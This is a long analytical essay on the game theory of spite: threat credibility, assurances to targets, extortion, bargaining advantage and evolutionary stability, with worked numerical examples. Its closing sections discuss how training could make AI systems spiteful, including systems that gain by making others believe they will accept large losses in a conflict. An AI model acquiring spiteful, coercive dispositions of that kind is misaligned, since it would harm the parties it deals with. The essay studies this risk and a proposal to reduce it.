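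Schelling says that the target's best defence is to do the forbidden thing before the other side makes its threat, when that side has neither an incentive nor a commitment to retaliate. This defence fails against a spiteful party, which has an incentive to retaliate whether or not it has made a threat.

A threatener can also leave it to chance whether the harm happens. Suppose A demands 10 and can take a step that has a one-in-four chance of getting out of hand, in which case B loses 50 and A loses 5. B's expected loss is 12.5, more than the 10 demanded, so B should give in. A's expected loss is only 1.25, which may be worth risking while B could still yield. If A instead carried out the full harm after B's final refusal, A would lose 5 and gain nothing.

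Schelling thought that limited wars deter partly in this way, since neither side can be sure of keeping them limited. The threatener runs this risk too. Baliga and Sjöström cite as an example the French and British expeditions into the Ohio River Valley in the 1750s. Both governments meant to claim territory without starting a war, but local commanders' actions led to a clash, and neither government found it possible to back down.

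Spite can make a threat credible without future dealings, a third party or a loss of control, but it can't support every threat. Schelling remarks that a threat may work even if carrying it out would hurt the threatener more than the target, as when someone threatens to smash an old car with a new one. A binding commitment could make that threat credible whatever the two cars were worth. If the new car were worth ten times as much as the old one, spite could make it credible only if the threatener put a weight of at least 10 on the target's loss.

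### B has to believe it

A spiteful A gets no money from a threat if B thinks A is selfish. Suppose the harm is 50, the cost of inflicting it is 5, and B thinks that one threatener in five is spiteful enough to carry out the threat (a weight above 0.1). A selfish B then expects to lose 10 by refusing, so it pays at most 10. Selfish threateners can collect this too, because making a threat costs them nothing and they can walk away if B refuses. If A demands 20 instead, B refuses, and one time in five B loses 50. A spiteful party therefore extracts less and does more harm when B thinks it is probably bluffing.

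Visible anger may make a threat more credible. In an experiment in *The Commitment Function of Angry Facial Expressions*, proposers in an ultimatum game saw a written threat from the responder together with a film clip of an angry or a neutral face. Proposers offered more to the angry face when the responder demanded 70 percent of the money, a threat that was not very credible, but the face made no difference when the responder demanded an equal split. An angry expression seems to matter only when the threat is not already credible.

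That experiment leaves open whether the angry face is accurate. *Predictably Angry* (2017) points out that anger can serve as a commitment only if others can tell in advance who will become angry, and if angry people actually act destructively. The experimenters photographed responders before the responders knew what game they would play. They then showed observers pairs of photographs, each with one responder who had rejected a low offer and one who had accepted, and concluded that faces carry a credible signal of destructive behaviour. Most states and firms, however, have weaker clues about one another than a face seen across a table.

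A threat can also create the anger that makes it credible. In the working draft *Credible Threats*, Dufwenberg, Li and Smith (2025) analyse a game in which B chooses first. B can share, which gives B 7 and A 13, or grab, which gives B 17 and A 3. If B grabs, A can accept the 3 or punish, which leaves both with nothing. By punishing, A gives up 3 to take 17 from B, so A needs a spite weight of about 0.18 to be willing to punish.

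In their model, A's weight is its proneness to anger multiplied by its frustration, which is how far the best it can still get falls short of what it expected. If A expected B to share, it expected 13 and can now get at most 3, so its frustration is 10. If A expected B to grab, its frustration is zero and it accepts. Now suppose A threatens to punish B for grabbing and expects B to believe the threat. A then expects 13 and will be angry if it gets 3, which makes the threat credible. If A had expected B not to believe the threat, getting 3 would not frustrate A, and it would not punish B.

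In one experiment, only some participants could send messages, and the researchers recorded beliefs before and after each message. Threats changed what people expected, deterred the other player from grabbing, and led to more costly punishment.

The target may become angry too. By the formula for B's limit, a B with a spite weight above 7/13 (about 0.54) would rather grab and leave both with nothing than give in. But Dufwenberg and co-authors prove that the two parties can't both be angry in equilibrium when everyone predicts play correctly and nobody randomizes.

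A would expect the grab, so it wouldn't be frustrated and would accept the 3. A threatener with a fixed spite weight would punish the grab whether or not it had expected it.

### How severe the harm is

So far the harm has had a fixed size. Often a threatener can choose how much to do, and each further unit costs more than the last. Suppose that harm of size h costs A

h²/(2c)

where a larger c means that harm is cheaper. With c = 100, a harm of 10 costs 0.5, a harm of 50 costs 12.5, and a harm of 100 costs 50. After a refusal, A keeps adding harm until one more unit would cost as much as it is worth to A. The next unit costs h/c and is worth α, so A stops at

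h = αc

Doubling A's spite weight therefore doubles the harm A does and quadruples A's own loss, so the total loss more than doubles. At a weight of 0.25, A does 25 of harm and loses 3.1. At 0.5, A does 50 of harm and loses 12.5.

If A instead has a single weapon of fixed size and must use all of it or none, it will use the weapon as long as its pleasure in the harm, αh, is at least the cost, h²/(2c). The largest credible threat is therefore 2αc, twice the harm A would choose freely. At a weight of 0.5, A could credibly threaten a harm of 100, which would cost it 50 and give it pleasure worth 50.

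A spiteful party that wants money thus has a reason to give up its less harmful options. If A can choose between harms of 50 and 100, B expects 50 whatever A announces, and a selfish B pays up to 50. If A can do only 100 or nothing, B pays up to 100. Schelling saw the same problem in nuclear strategy, where being ready to fight a limited war can weaken the threat of massive retaliation because it keeps a less destructive response available.

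If A wants only payment and relies on a commitment to be believed, it has no reason to threaten more than it takes to make B pay. Schelling observes that promising too much hurts the promiser when the promise succeeds, whereas threatening too much hurts the threatener only when the threat fails. But threats do fail, because the message may not arrive, B may already have committed itself, or A may have misjudged what B minds losing.

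Threatening a chance of punishment can leave the threatener better off than threatening certain punishment. Suppose the target gains 1 by defying the threat but loses 4 if punished. The threatener gets 1 if the target complies, nothing if the target defies the threat and goes unpunished, and loses 4 if it punishes. A one-in-five chance of punishment is just enough to deter. If 30 percent of threats fail whatever their size, a threat of certain punishment gives the threatener an average of −0.5, which is worse than making no threat. A threat of a one-in-five chance gives it 0.46.

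Spite removes this reason for restraint. Punishing leaves the threatener 4 worse off and the target 5 worse off, so a threatener who puts a weight above 0.8 on the target's loss prefers certain punishment. In the example with c = 100, a harm of just over 10 would make a selfish B pay 10. A selfish threatener that had to commit itself would choose about that much harm, while one with a weight of 0.5 would choose 50. If one demand in ten failed, the average combined loss to the two sides would be 6.3 instead of about 1.

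### Total expected damage

The expected damage from threats is the number of threats made, times the chance that B refuses, times the chance that A then carries out the threat, times what both sides lose when A does. Spite affects all four factors. Selfish parties with no other source of credibility never carry out costly one-off threats, so the expected damage without spite is zero, and spite can only raise it or leave it unchanged.

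Spite could lower the damage if A already carries out some of its threats for other reasons. Suppose A demands 15 and threatens a harm of 50 at a cost to itself of 5, and concern for its reputation makes it follow through a quarter of the time. A selfish B expects to lose 12.5 by refusing, which is less than 15, so it refuses. The expected damage to both sides is a quarter of 55, or about 13.8. If A were known to put a spiteful weight above 0.1 on B's losses, B would expect A to follow through every time, so B would pay and there would be no damage.

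When A chooses the severity, more spite makes B less likely to refuse but makes each refusal more destructive. Suppose again that c = 100 and that B knows A's weight. If B gives in, it loses something beyond the payment. This extra loss is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 50, and only B knows its size. The table compares an A that always demands 25 with an A that chooses the demand that is best for it.

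| A's spite weight | Loss to both sides if A does the harm | Chance of refusal, demand of 25 | Expected damage | A's best demand | Chance of refusal | Expected damage |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.25 | 28.1 | 100% | 28.1 | 13.8 | 78% | 21.8 |
| 0.5 | 62.5 | 50% | 31.3 | 29.2 | 58% | 36.5 |
| 0.75 | 103.1 | 0% | 0 | 45.5 | 41% | 42.4 |
| 1 | 150 | 0% | 0 | 62.5 | 25% | 37.5 |

If A's demand is fixed, damage first rises with the weight A puts on spite and then falls to zero, because every B would rather pay 25 than lose 75. If A can raise its demand, it uses its greater credibility to ask for more, and damage keeps rising until the weight is well above 0.5. Doubling the weight more than doubles the loss from each threat A carries out, so refusals have to fall by more than half for the average damage per threat made to go down.

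Total damage also depends on the number of threats. As the weight rises from 0.75 to 1, the expected damage per threat falls from 42.4 to 37.5, but a 13 percent increase in the number of threats would cancel that reduction. An increase is likely, since a more credible threat is more profitable to make. Clifton warns that making commitments more credible could likewise embolden parties to commit to threats more often and increase total losses. Credibility that comes from spite also encourages more threats, and it makes the harm more severe.

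Damage is higher still if B underestimates A's spite. Suppose A's weight is 0.5 but B thinks it is 0.25, and expects a harm of 25 instead of 50. A's best demand is then 16.7, B refuses 83 percent of the time, and the expected damage is 52.1 instead of 36.5. Macé and colleagues expect agents to underestimate the spite of AI systems in this way. Other agents may not know what shaped a system's preferences, or may have committed to a policy before they could take those preferences into account, so their behaviour may change little when the system becomes more spiteful.

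## Why a spiteful threatener may have nothing to offer in return

B will pay A only if paying prevents the harm A threatens. Suppose A demands 10 and can destroy 50 of B's resources at a cost of 5 to itself. With a spite weight of 0.5, A values B's loss at 25, so it gains 20 by doing the harm whether or not B has paid. B loses 50 if it refuses and 60 if it pays, so it refuses, and it would refuse any other demand too.

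Schelling wrote in *Arms and Influence* (1966) that "the object of a threat is to give somebody a choice". Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro build on this passage in *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances* (2021). Someone who says "one more step and I shoot" must also convey an implied promise, or assurance, that he won't shoot if the other person stops. Pauly argues in *Damned If They Do, Damned If They Don't* (2024) that even severe and credible threats can fail when the target doubts this assurance.

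A selfish threatener gives this assurance without trying, because once B has paid, doing the harm would cost A 5 and bring it nothing. According to the introduction to Pauly's later book on coercion, *When Do Threats Work?*, scholars who extended the bargaining model of war to threats assumed for this reason that assurance was automatic. The assumption fails if A is spiteful enough to find harming B worth the cost.

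### A weight on each side of the threshold

For a threat to be both credible and avoidable, A must want to do the harm after a refusal but not after a payment:

A's weight after payment < k/h < A's weight after refusal

Here k/h is 5/50, or 0.1. If A's weight is 0.05 after a payment and 0.3 after a refusal, A meets the condition. If the weights are 0.2 and 0.5, A does the harm whatever B does, and if they are 0.05 and 0.08, A never does. A fixed weight can't be both below and above 0.1, so generalized spite alone never meets the condition.

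This changes some of the damage figures in the previous section, which assumed that A holds back after a payment. There, an A with a weight of 0.75 that demanded 25 did no damage, because every B paid. If that weight is fixed, A collects the money and does the harm anyway, and the two sides lose 103.1 every time.

The condition can also fail because the harm costs A too little. Suppose A's spite weight is 0.05 after B pays and 0.3 after B refuses. A then carries out a harm of 50 only after a refusal if the cost to A is between 2.5 and 15. At a cost of 20, A never does it, and at a cost of 1, A does it even after B pays. A can therefore become worse at extortion when harming B becomes less costly, because B has no reason to pay if the harm will follow anyway.

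Cebul and colleagues make a similar argument about states, without assuming any spite. A powerful state's threats are more credible, but its assurances are less credible, because it risks little by making another demand. In March 2018 they surveyed 1,028 Americans about an imagined crisis in which China demands that the United States recognize its claim to islands that Japan administers. Some respondents read that China was the stronger power in the region, and others read that the United States was. Those who read that China was stronger thought it more likely to challenge American forces if the United States refused, but also more likely to do so if the United States gave in. The second effect was about half as large as the first, so Chinese power made respondents more willing to concede overall. The respondents were members of the public judging a hypothetical case, and they had reason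 to fear further pressure for gain, which a state could stop once it had what it wanted.

B may not know which kind of threatener it faces. If B expects harm with probability r after refusing and q after paying, a selfish B pays at most (r − q)h. Suppose one threatener in five harms only those who refuse, one in five has a fixed weight of 0.5 and does harm either way, and the rest are selfish and do none. B then faces harm 40 percent of the time if it refuses and 20 percent if it pays, so it pays up to 10. B would pay the same if the fixed-weight threateners were selfish, so their spite doesn't raise the payment, though they can still collect it and then do the harm.

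In the WannaCry attack of May 2017, hackers linked to North Korea locked the files on 230,000 computers and demanded $300 to $600 to unlock them. *The True Sources of Coercive Leverage*, the conclusion of Pauly's book, reports that the hackers made little effort to restore files and that only 300 victims had paid after a week. Pauly attributes the low number of payments to the lack of assurance that paying would get the files back. Victims who had backups, or nothing valuable on the computer, had no reason to pay either.

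### Spite that depends on the refusal

A vengeful threatener, whose spite depends on what B does, can meet the condition without outside help. In Dufwenberg, Li and Smith's model of anger, a threatener who expects compliance and gets it isn't frustrated, so has no wish to punish.

But B must be able to remove whatever is making A spiteful. Suppose each unresolved grievance adds 0.2 to A's weight, and A has two. If B settles one, A's weight falls from 0.4 to 0.2, still above 0.1, so B gains nothing. Pauly describes this problem in states that punish for ordinary political reasons. South Africa's leaders refused to sign the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty in the 1970s and 1980s because they expected the sanctions over apartheid to continue even if they signed. *The Assurance Dilemma*, another chapter of the book, mentions Schelling's remark that his children defied him when they saw he was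 "mad already".

Complying can also make A angrier, for example by revealing an offence it didn't know about. The same chapter suggests that this anger may lead a coercer to decide that no bargain is acceptable. According to Pauly, Iraq in the 1990s admitted only as much about its weapons programmes as it thought its opponents already knew.

Vengefulness doesn't help a threatener that already has strong generalized spite. If A's weight is 0.5 after a payment and 0.8 after a refusal, A destroys the 50 either way, so B has a reason to pay only if A can choose how much harm to do. In the earlier example with c = 100, A would do 50 of harm after a payment and 80 after a refusal, so a selfish B would pay up to 30 to reduce the harm.

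### Payments that A would lose by doing the harm

When A threatens to fight over a prize, any payment B makes from the prize would also be at stake in the fight. In the earlier example, A held 45 of the 100, demanded another 10, and would fight after a refusal if its weight was above one third. If B pays, A holds 55 and B holds 45. Fighting would then cost A 15 and B only 5, so A would fight only if its weight was above 3. With any fixed weight between one third and 3, A's threat is therefore credible, and B can avoid the fight by paying.

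However, the demand must be large enough. An A with a weight of 0.5 will accept no less than 46.7, so if it demanded only 1 and got it, it would still want to fight. Kydd and McManus, in *Threats and Assurances in Crisis Bargaining*, likewise conclude that states need to give assurances only when war would follow without them, whereas threats are useful in many more situations.

A payment can also make A more likely to win a later fight. When Czechoslovakia ceded the Sudetenland to Germany in 1938, it gave up its border fortifications as well. Suppose that handing over the 10 raises A's chance of winning from 50 to 60 percent. A selfish A would then need at least 50 to keep the peace, and it has 55. An A with a spite weight of 0.5 would need 56.7, so it would attack.

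The threat to destroy 50 works in the same way if carrying it out makes A lose the payment. A third party could hold the money and return it to B if A does the harm. An A with a weight of 0.5 gains 20 from doing the harm, and each unit returned to B lowers A's payoff by 1.5, so a payment of 13.3 is enough to restrain A. B could instead pay with a share in whatever A threatens to destroy, which would also have to be worth at least 13.3.

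A could instead sell B the weapon. This works no matter how spiteful A is, if A has no other way to do the harm and the price is high enough. But if B pays first, A would rather keep the weapon and use it, and if A hands it over first, B no longer has to pay. So they have to exchange at the same moment or use a third party.

### Future payments and binding promises

A payment that A already has can't restrain it, but the prospect of more can. Shavell and Spier analyse a threatener that gains from doing the harm and can do it only once. If both sides know which round is the last, the threatener does the harm and gets no money. It would do the harm in the last round whatever B paid, so B pays nothing then. The threatener therefore has no reason to wait in the round before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. If there is no last round, B can pay a little each time, and the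 threatener may hold back to keep receiving payments.

Suppose both sides value a unit in the next round at 0.9 of a unit now. In the example, A holds back if B pays about 1.5 a round, and a selfish B is willing to pay up to 5. B never buys its way out, because A will do the harm once the payments stop. A set of lecture slides, the University of Helsinki's *Schelling on bargaining* (2005), works through a model of this kind and notes that it has another equilibrium, in which B pays nothing and A does the harm immediately. (The slides give a slightly lower minimum payment, because they count the one A has just received, which A would keep anyway.)

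A's reputation with other targets can also restrain it. If harming B after a payment would make A lose more than 20 in later dealings, an A with a weight of 0.5 holds back. Cebul and colleagues tested the effect of a reputation for restraint in the same survey. Some respondents read that China had kept to an earlier agreement with Vietnam over other islands, and others read that it had pressed Vietnam for more. The first group was about 13 percent less willing to resist China's demand, and no less convinced that China would act on its threat.

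A state's record of restraint may reassure people because the state has a reputation to lose and because its past behaviour is evidence that it wants little. If A is spiteful, perhaps only the first reason applies. A might have held back only to keep its targets paying, in which case it would stop holding back once it expected no more payments.

A could also make its promise binding by agreeing to a penalty for breaking it. When A's weight is 0.5, the penalty must be at least 20 if the money goes to an outsider, but only 13.3 if it goes to B as compensation, because A dislikes enriching B. Compensation of 50 would restrain any A, however spiteful, since B would end up no worse off and A would have lost 55.

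The table shows how much harder each method becomes as A's fixed weight rises. The second column applies both to a payment that A must return if it does the harm and to compensation paid to B. The third column gives the minimum value both sides must place on a unit in the next round, relative to a unit now, for continuing payments to work.

| A's spite weight | Returnable payment or compensation | Value of next round | Penalty paid to an outsider |
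| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 13.3 | 0.27 | 20 |
| 3 | 36.3 | 0.73 | 145 |
| 10 | 45 | 0.9 | 495 |

A selfish B would pay up to 50, so returnable payments can work at any weight. But someone has to hold the money, and compensation requires someone to collect it from A. Courts won't enforce an extortionist's contract with its victim, and a powerful state can pressure the third party. *The Assurance Dilemma* gives an example from 2023, when the United States agreed to unfreeze $6 billion of Iranian money in return for five detainees, with Qatar as guarantor. Iran released the detainees, but after Hamas attacked Israel, the United States pressed Qatar to refreeze the money before Iran had used any of it.

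A binding promise also has to leave the threat in place until B pays. If A locked its weapon away for good before then, B would have no reason to pay. Steps that make a threat more credible tend to make the assurance less credible, a general trade-off that Pauly calls the assurance dilemma. In Pauly's cases, coercers punished compliant targets for reasons that included having other demands and losing control of their allies. These cases show how much assurance matters to targets, but not how often spite undermines it.

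### Which kinds of spite support extortion

Hirshleifer (1993), in *The Affections and the Passions*, separates stable malevolence towards particular people from anger at what someone has done. He argues that either can induce a self-interested party to cooperate, within limits. When the threat is a one-off threat to destroy something, anger at a refusal can be enough by itself to make B pay. Stable malevolence can't, because the threat is empty if the malevolence is below k/h, and B gains nothing by paying if it is above k/h.

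Mild generalized spite can help support a threat without undermining the assurance that payment will prevent the harm, provided something else supplies the rest of the motive. The A with a weight of 0.06 in the previous section would carry out its threat if backing down would cost it 2 in reputation. Once B has paid, A has no reputation to defend. B's loss is worth only 3 to A and carrying out the threat costs 5, so A holds back.

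If A has had the weapon for years without using it, A's weight is probably below 0.1 as long as nobody provokes it. B can then be somewhat confident that paying will be enough, though A's restraint doesn't show whether it would act after a refusal. B learns much less if A has only just acquired the weapon. Cebul and colleagues report a similar observation by Schelling about nuclear deterrence, that a state's inaction so far reinforces its assurance.

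If B concludes that A will do the harm whether or not B pays, it will spend its money on protection instead. Suppose B could destroy A's weapon first, at a cost of 30. B does better to pay a vengeful A that demands 10, but it does better to attack an A with a fixed weight of 0.5 and nothing to restrain it, even if that A has made no demand.

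## When being spiteful pays

Spite can also make a party richer. An opponent who knows that the party is hard to satisfy may offer it more and be less willing to take anything from it.

In the running example, suppose B is selfish, knows A's spite weight and makes the only offer. B offers the least that A will accept, which is 40 if A is selfish, 50 if A's weight is 1 and 55 if it is 3. Spite therefore gives A a material gain of 10 or 15 without a fight. If A makes the only offer instead, spite gains it nothing, because a selfish A would already demand 60. If the two sides split the bargaining range down the middle, A gets 55 with a weight of 1, compared with 50 without spite.

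Spite can also protect what A already has. Suppose each side holds 50, B can seize part of A's half, and each side would lose 10 in a fight. A selfish A lets B take up to 10 rather than fight. An A with a spite weight of 0.5 fights over any loss above 3.3, so a B that knows this takes no more than that. At this weight A doesn't want to start a fight, because it would lose as much as B. Above a weight of 1, A would attack even if B took nothing, and B could keep the peace only by handing something over.

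A can gain from being spiteful even when some disputes end in fights. In Baliga and Sjöström's game of simultaneous challenges, with the numbers used earlier and fighting costs of 10, a weight of 0.5 raises A's average payoff from 49.5 to 50.2 and lowers B's from the same starting point to 48.6.

### Competing firms

Koçkesen and colleagues look for general conditions under which players who care about their relative payoff earn more than selfish ones. They start from games in which every player has the same options and the same material payoffs. Some players are selfish, and the rest also care about their relative payoff. The second group has a "strategic advantage" if its members earn strictly more than the selfish players in every equilibrium where the members of each group act alike.

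One of their cases is two firms that sell the same product and choose how much to produce. Suppose the price is 100 minus the firms' total output and production costs nothing. Two selfish firms each produce 33.3 and earn 1,111. The table shows what happens if firm 2 is spiteful. To keep the arithmetic simple, it uses a fixed spite weight instead of their relative-payoff formula.

| Firm 2's spite weight | Firm 1's output | Firm 2's output | Firm 1's profit | Firm 2's profit | Profit of each if both have this weight |
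| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 33.3 | 33.3 | 1,111 | 1,111 | 1,111 |
| 0.5 | 28.6 | 42.9 | 816 | 1,224 | 800 |
| 1 | 25 | 50 | 625 | 1,250 | 0 |
| 3 | 16.7 | 66.7 | 278 | 1,111 | 0 |

Extra output from firm 2 lowers the price that firm 1 receives. A spiteful firm 2 counts that as a gain, so it produces more than a selfish firm would. Firm 1 expects this and cuts its own output, and firm 2 profits from the cut.

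At a weight of 3, firm 2 earns four times as much as its rival but no more than it would have earned without spite. Above 3, it earns less than it would have without spite, though still more than its rival. A strategic advantage in this sense therefore means earning more than the selfish players in the same game, even if the player gains nothing by becoming spiteful. Someone choosing whether to be spiteful would care about that gain.

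An owner can create such a preference by hiring a manager and tying the manager's pay to the firm's relative profit. Koçkesen and colleagues prove that an owner facing a selfish rival will always do this to some extent if the rival can see the contract. In the example, the owner's best weight is 1, which earns the firm 1,250. But if both owners hire managers like this, each chooses a weight of one third and each firm earns 938, less than the 1,111 they would earn if neither did.

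### Which games give the advantage

The theorems cover two families of games. The first is supermodular games, where a higher action by one player makes a higher action more worthwhile for the others. Price competition between firms that sell slightly different products is usually supermodular, because when one firm raises its price, the other has more reason to raise its own. In these games, a single spiteful player earns more than the selfish players in every equilibrium where it acts differently from them.

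Suppose there are two players, and the selfish one chooses action a and earns more than the spiteful one, who chooses b. Since a is the best reply to b, the structure of the game implies that a is also a better reply to a than b is. By switching to a, the spiteful player would therefore raise its own payoff and match the selfish player's. It would prefer this, so the original choices were not an equilibrium.

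In submodular games, such as the output example, a higher action by one player makes a higher action less worthwhile for the others. Here the result needs extra conditions. Each player's action must consistently hurt the others or consistently help them, and the game between selfish players must have no equilibrium in which they act differently. (If there are several spiteful players, both families also need payoffs to follow actions, so that whoever takes the higher action always earns more, or always earns less.)

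A game of chicken does not meet the last of the conditions for submodular games. If both players yield, each gets 10. If one stands firm and the other yields, they get 15 and 5, and if both stand firm, each gets 1. Suppose a selfish player stands firm. A spiteful opponent can yield and get 5, or give up 4 to make the selfish player lose 14. If the weight it puts on the other player's loss is below 0.29, it yields, and the selfish player gets 15. Above 0.29 it stands firm whatever the selfish player does, so the selfish player yields and the spiteful one gets 15. A little spite therefore doesn't guarantee an advantage in this game, and two players with weights above 0.29 both stand firm and get 1 each.

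Spite can even rule out the outcome that is best for the spiteful player. Koçkesen and colleagues give an example of a game with three equilibria when both players are selfish. In one, the first player gets 2 and the second gets 3. If the second player cares about its own payoff multiplied by its relative payoff, it prefers getting 2 and leaving the first player with nothing, so this equilibrium disappears. In the only remaining equilibrium, the spiteful player gets 2 and the selfish player gets 3.

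### Contests

Contests in which each side chooses how much to spend don't fit neatly into either family. Guse and Hehenkamp (2006), in *The strategic advantage of interdependent preferences in rent-seeking contests*, find that players who care about relative payoff earn more than selfish ones in two-player contests. The same holds in larger contests unless extra spending becomes much more effective as a player spends more. In that case there are other equilibria, including one in which the selfish players earn more. Hehenkamp (2006), in *The strategic advantage of negatively interdependent preferences in action-monotonic games*, derives conditions for this advantage in all games in which payoffs follow actions, and gives examples outside both families.

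In the earlier contest between equally strong sides for a prize of 100, two selfish sides each spend 25 and expect to earn 25. If only A has a spite weight of 0.5, A spends 36 and B spends 24. A then expects to earn 24 and B expects 16, so A does better than B but slightly worse than it would without spite. No spite weight raises A's expected payoff above 25 in this contest.

A gains if the two sides bargain before they fight. B now expects only 16 from fighting, so it will concede up to 84, compared with 75 to a selfish A. The least A will accept also rises, from 25 to 44. Spite is then worth 9 to A even when A makes the only offer. It was worth nothing in the running example because the cost of fighting was fixed, so B had no more reason to fear a spiteful opponent than a selfish one.

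### When spiteful parties meet each other

The benefit depends on who else is spiteful. Suppose parties meet in random pairs, know each other's weights, and split the range down the middle if there is one. In the running example, a party with a weight of 0.5 gets 53.3 from a selfish opponent and 50 from one like itself. A selfish party gets 50 from a selfish opponent and 46.7 from a spiteful one. The spiteful party does better whichever opponent it meets, so if successful traits spread, spite would take over. Everyone would then get 50 again, but the range would be 6.7 wide instead of 20. A slightly more spiteful party would then do better than the rest, and this would continue until the weights were close to 1 and the range had almost disappeared.

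Strong spite doesn't spread to the whole population. Two parties with spite weights of 3 can't reach a settlement and get 40 each, while a selfish party who meets a spiteful one gets 42.5. Spiteful parties therefore do better than selfish ones only while they make up less than three quarters of the population. At that share, 56 percent of meetings end in a fight, and both types average 44.4, compared with the 50 everybody would get if nobody were spiteful.

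Little and Zeitzoff analyse a similar problem in *A Bargaining Theory of Conflict with Evolutionary Preferences*. In their model, preferences spread when their holders do well. Selection then produces biases like those that psychologists find in people, and they conclude that these biases inevitably lead to conflict, even though toughness also brings better bargains.

This trade-off appears in the running example if B makes the only offer but can misjudge the least A will accept by up to 5 in either direction. B then chooses between an offer A is sure to accept and a lower one A might refuse.

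| A's spite weight | B's estimate of A's minimum | B's offer | Chance of a fight | A's average payoff | B's average payoff |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 40 | 45 | 0% | 45 | 55 |
| 0.33 | 45 | 50 | 0% | 50 | 50 |
| 1 | 50 | 52.5 | 25% | 49.4 | 45.6 |
| 3 | 55 | 55 | 50% | 47.5 | 42.5 |

A does best with a spite weight of one third. More spite still brings it higher offers, but it refuses them more often, because B finds it too expensive to make offers that A is sure to accept. *The evolutionary role of toughness in bargaining* (2004) reaches a similar conclusion for a class of bargaining procedures in which parties differ in toughness and the more successful types become more common. In the long run, the population consists of moderately tough bargainers.

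### What others have to see

In all these examples B knows roughly how spiteful A is. Suppose instead that B can't tell a selfish A, which would accept 40, from a spiteful A with a weight of 1, which needs 50. As with the uncertain proposer discussed earlier, B makes the safe offer of 50 only if more than half of the parties it might face are spiteful. In that case selfish parties get 50 too. Otherwise B offers 40, the spiteful parties refuse, and both types end up with 40. Either way, spiteful and selfish parties get the same amount, so selection based on success doesn't favour spite.

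Others can learn a party's preferences by watching it. *Making Sense of Unexpected Preferences*, a thesis, assumes that opponents learn about preferences from earlier plays of a game, and applies the idea to plea bargaining between a prosecutor and a defence attorney. A prosecutor's regular opponents can learn this way more easily than two states in their first crisis. A selfish party also has a reason to act spitefully while others are watching, if it expects better offers as a result.

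For spite to pay, opponents must also adjust to what they see. *Evolutionary Stability of Other-Regarding Preferences Under Complexity Costs* (DiGiovanni, Macé and Clifton) studies a family of two-player games that includes the output example. Possajennikov had earlier found the weight that selection favours in these games if players know each other's preferences and respond to them. For the two firms, it is one third, the same weight that the owners chose for their managers.

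DiGiovanni and colleagues then add players that commit to a fixed action and ignore the opponent's preferences. If firm 1 has committed to an output of 33.3, a spiteful firm 2 with a weight of one third produces 38.9 and earns 1,080, less than the 1,111 it would earn if selfish. With such committed players in the population, spite is no longer the only stable outcome. If working out a response to each opponent reduces a player's payoff even slightly compared with acting out of habit, the only stable strategy is to play the ordinary selfish equilibrium every time.

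The result changes again when players face many different games. A player needs a separate habit for each game, but one preference can guide play in all of them. In simulations with two games, the population settled on a shared preference when the penalty for each separate habit was large enough. That preference was spiteful if the games in which players harmed each other were frequent or severe enough, and slightly altruistic if harmful and helpful games were equally common and equally strong. The simulations had only ten players and 30 rounds, and the outcome was sensitive to the assumed penalty, so they are better evidence that spite can persist than that it will persist.

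Selection can also favour spite that nobody sees, if it rewards doing better than others. In *Evolutionary determinants of war*, a party gets ahead of its rival by giving up resources to make the rival lose more, even if the rival's offers don't change. Konrad and Morath stress that frequent fighting is not an advantage in itself. This kind of selection doesn't require states to die out, because governments may copy policies that seem to have served others well. The spiteful party gets ahead of its rival but doesn't become richer, because both sides end up spending more on the fight.

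### When kindness weakens an agreement

Altruism can have the opposite effect to spite and leave a party with worse terms. In the running example, an altruist with a weight of −0.25 will settle for 33.3, so a selfish B that makes the only offer will keep 66.7. The altruist gets less than the 40 it would expect from fighting, but it accepts because it values B's gain.

Bernheim and Stark (1988), in *Altruism within the Family Reconsidered*, criticize the view that altruism always improves life in groups and families. They argue that altruists are easy to exploit and may be very reluctant to punish betrayal, which makes it hard for them to enforce agreements. Suppose A can punish a betrayal by giving up 2 to make B lose 12, and that punishing would protect future dealings worth 4 to A. A selfish A punishes, because 4 is more than 2. An altruistic A, with a spite weight of −0.25, also minds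 B's loss, so punishing feels like losing 5, and A lets the betrayal pass. B can predict this and has less reason to keep the agreement. With a spite weight of 0.1, punishing feels like losing only 0.8, so A would punish even if much less were at stake. A still wouldn't harm a B that had kept its word, because that would feel like losing 0.8 with no future gain to make up for it.

According to *Altruism within the Family Reconsidered*, an altruist may take undesirable actions to discourage later exploitation. This can leave everyone worse off, including the person who exploits the altruist. For instance, a parent who knows they will always rescue a spendthrift child might lock up savings that both could have used.

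Altruism can also pay, for example when the two firms' products complement each other. If each unit that one firm produces raises the other's price by half a unit, selection favours a weight of −1/3 by Possajennikov's formula. Two firms with that weight earn 4,688 each, against 4,444 if both are selfish. An altruist also has less reason than a selfish party to break an agreement, which Bernheim and Stark leave aside in their argument about punishment.

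### Would a less spiteful AI system get worse offers?

Macé and colleagues apply the same reasoning to their own proposal to make AI systems less spiteful. If a system serves its users' aims, and a competitor can see that it has become easier to satisfy, the competitor will offer it less. They reply that other agents will underreact to the change, because of the ignorance and earlier commitments mentioned in connection with threats.

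Suppose that a spiteful A has a weight of 1 and B makes the only offer. Some Bs read A's weight correctly and offer the least A will accept, while others offer 45 to everyone. A spiteful A gets 50 from the first kind of B, and it refuses the second kind's offer and expects 40 from fighting. A selfish A gets 40 from the first kind and 45 from the second. So A gains by losing its spite only if fewer than a third of its opponents read it correctly. The change never lowers the two sides' combined total, since it turns some fights into settlements and otherwise only moves resources from A to B. But someone who cares mainly about what A's users get has reason to remove A's spite only if opponents underreact to it a good deal.

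Opponents may not keep mistaking systems without spite for spiteful ones. A spiteful system that benefits from its reputation has a reason to prove that it is spiteful, perhaps by letting others inspect a copy of it, as Clifton suggests AI systems might do. If spiteful systems can prove this and do, opponents will conclude that any system that offers no proof is easy to satisfy. Even without inspecting a system, opponents would probably notice an industry standard for removing spite, though they might miss one developer's change to its training data.

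The argument from earlier commitments is stronger when B has committed to a fixed offer, because removing A's spite can't lower that offer and stops A from fighting over something B couldn't have improved. But B could instead commit to a rule, such as always offering the least that the other side will accept. The offer would then depend on A's preferences as soon as B learned them.

Underreaction is also hard to reconcile with Macé and colleagues' suggestion that training could favour a spiteful system because other agents come to believe it will accept large losses in a conflict, and so comply with its demands. That requires the other agents to react. Both claims could be true if systems learn each other's habits while training together and later deal with strangers. Where opponents do react, however, the conditions that make spite likely to develop are also those in which removing it is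 most disadvantageous. Underreaction is not a problem for the idea that spite comes from training a system to outscore others, because lowering a rival's score helps whether or not the rival reacts. Macé and colleagues suggest selecting systems on their absolute performance instead, which would remove that incentive.

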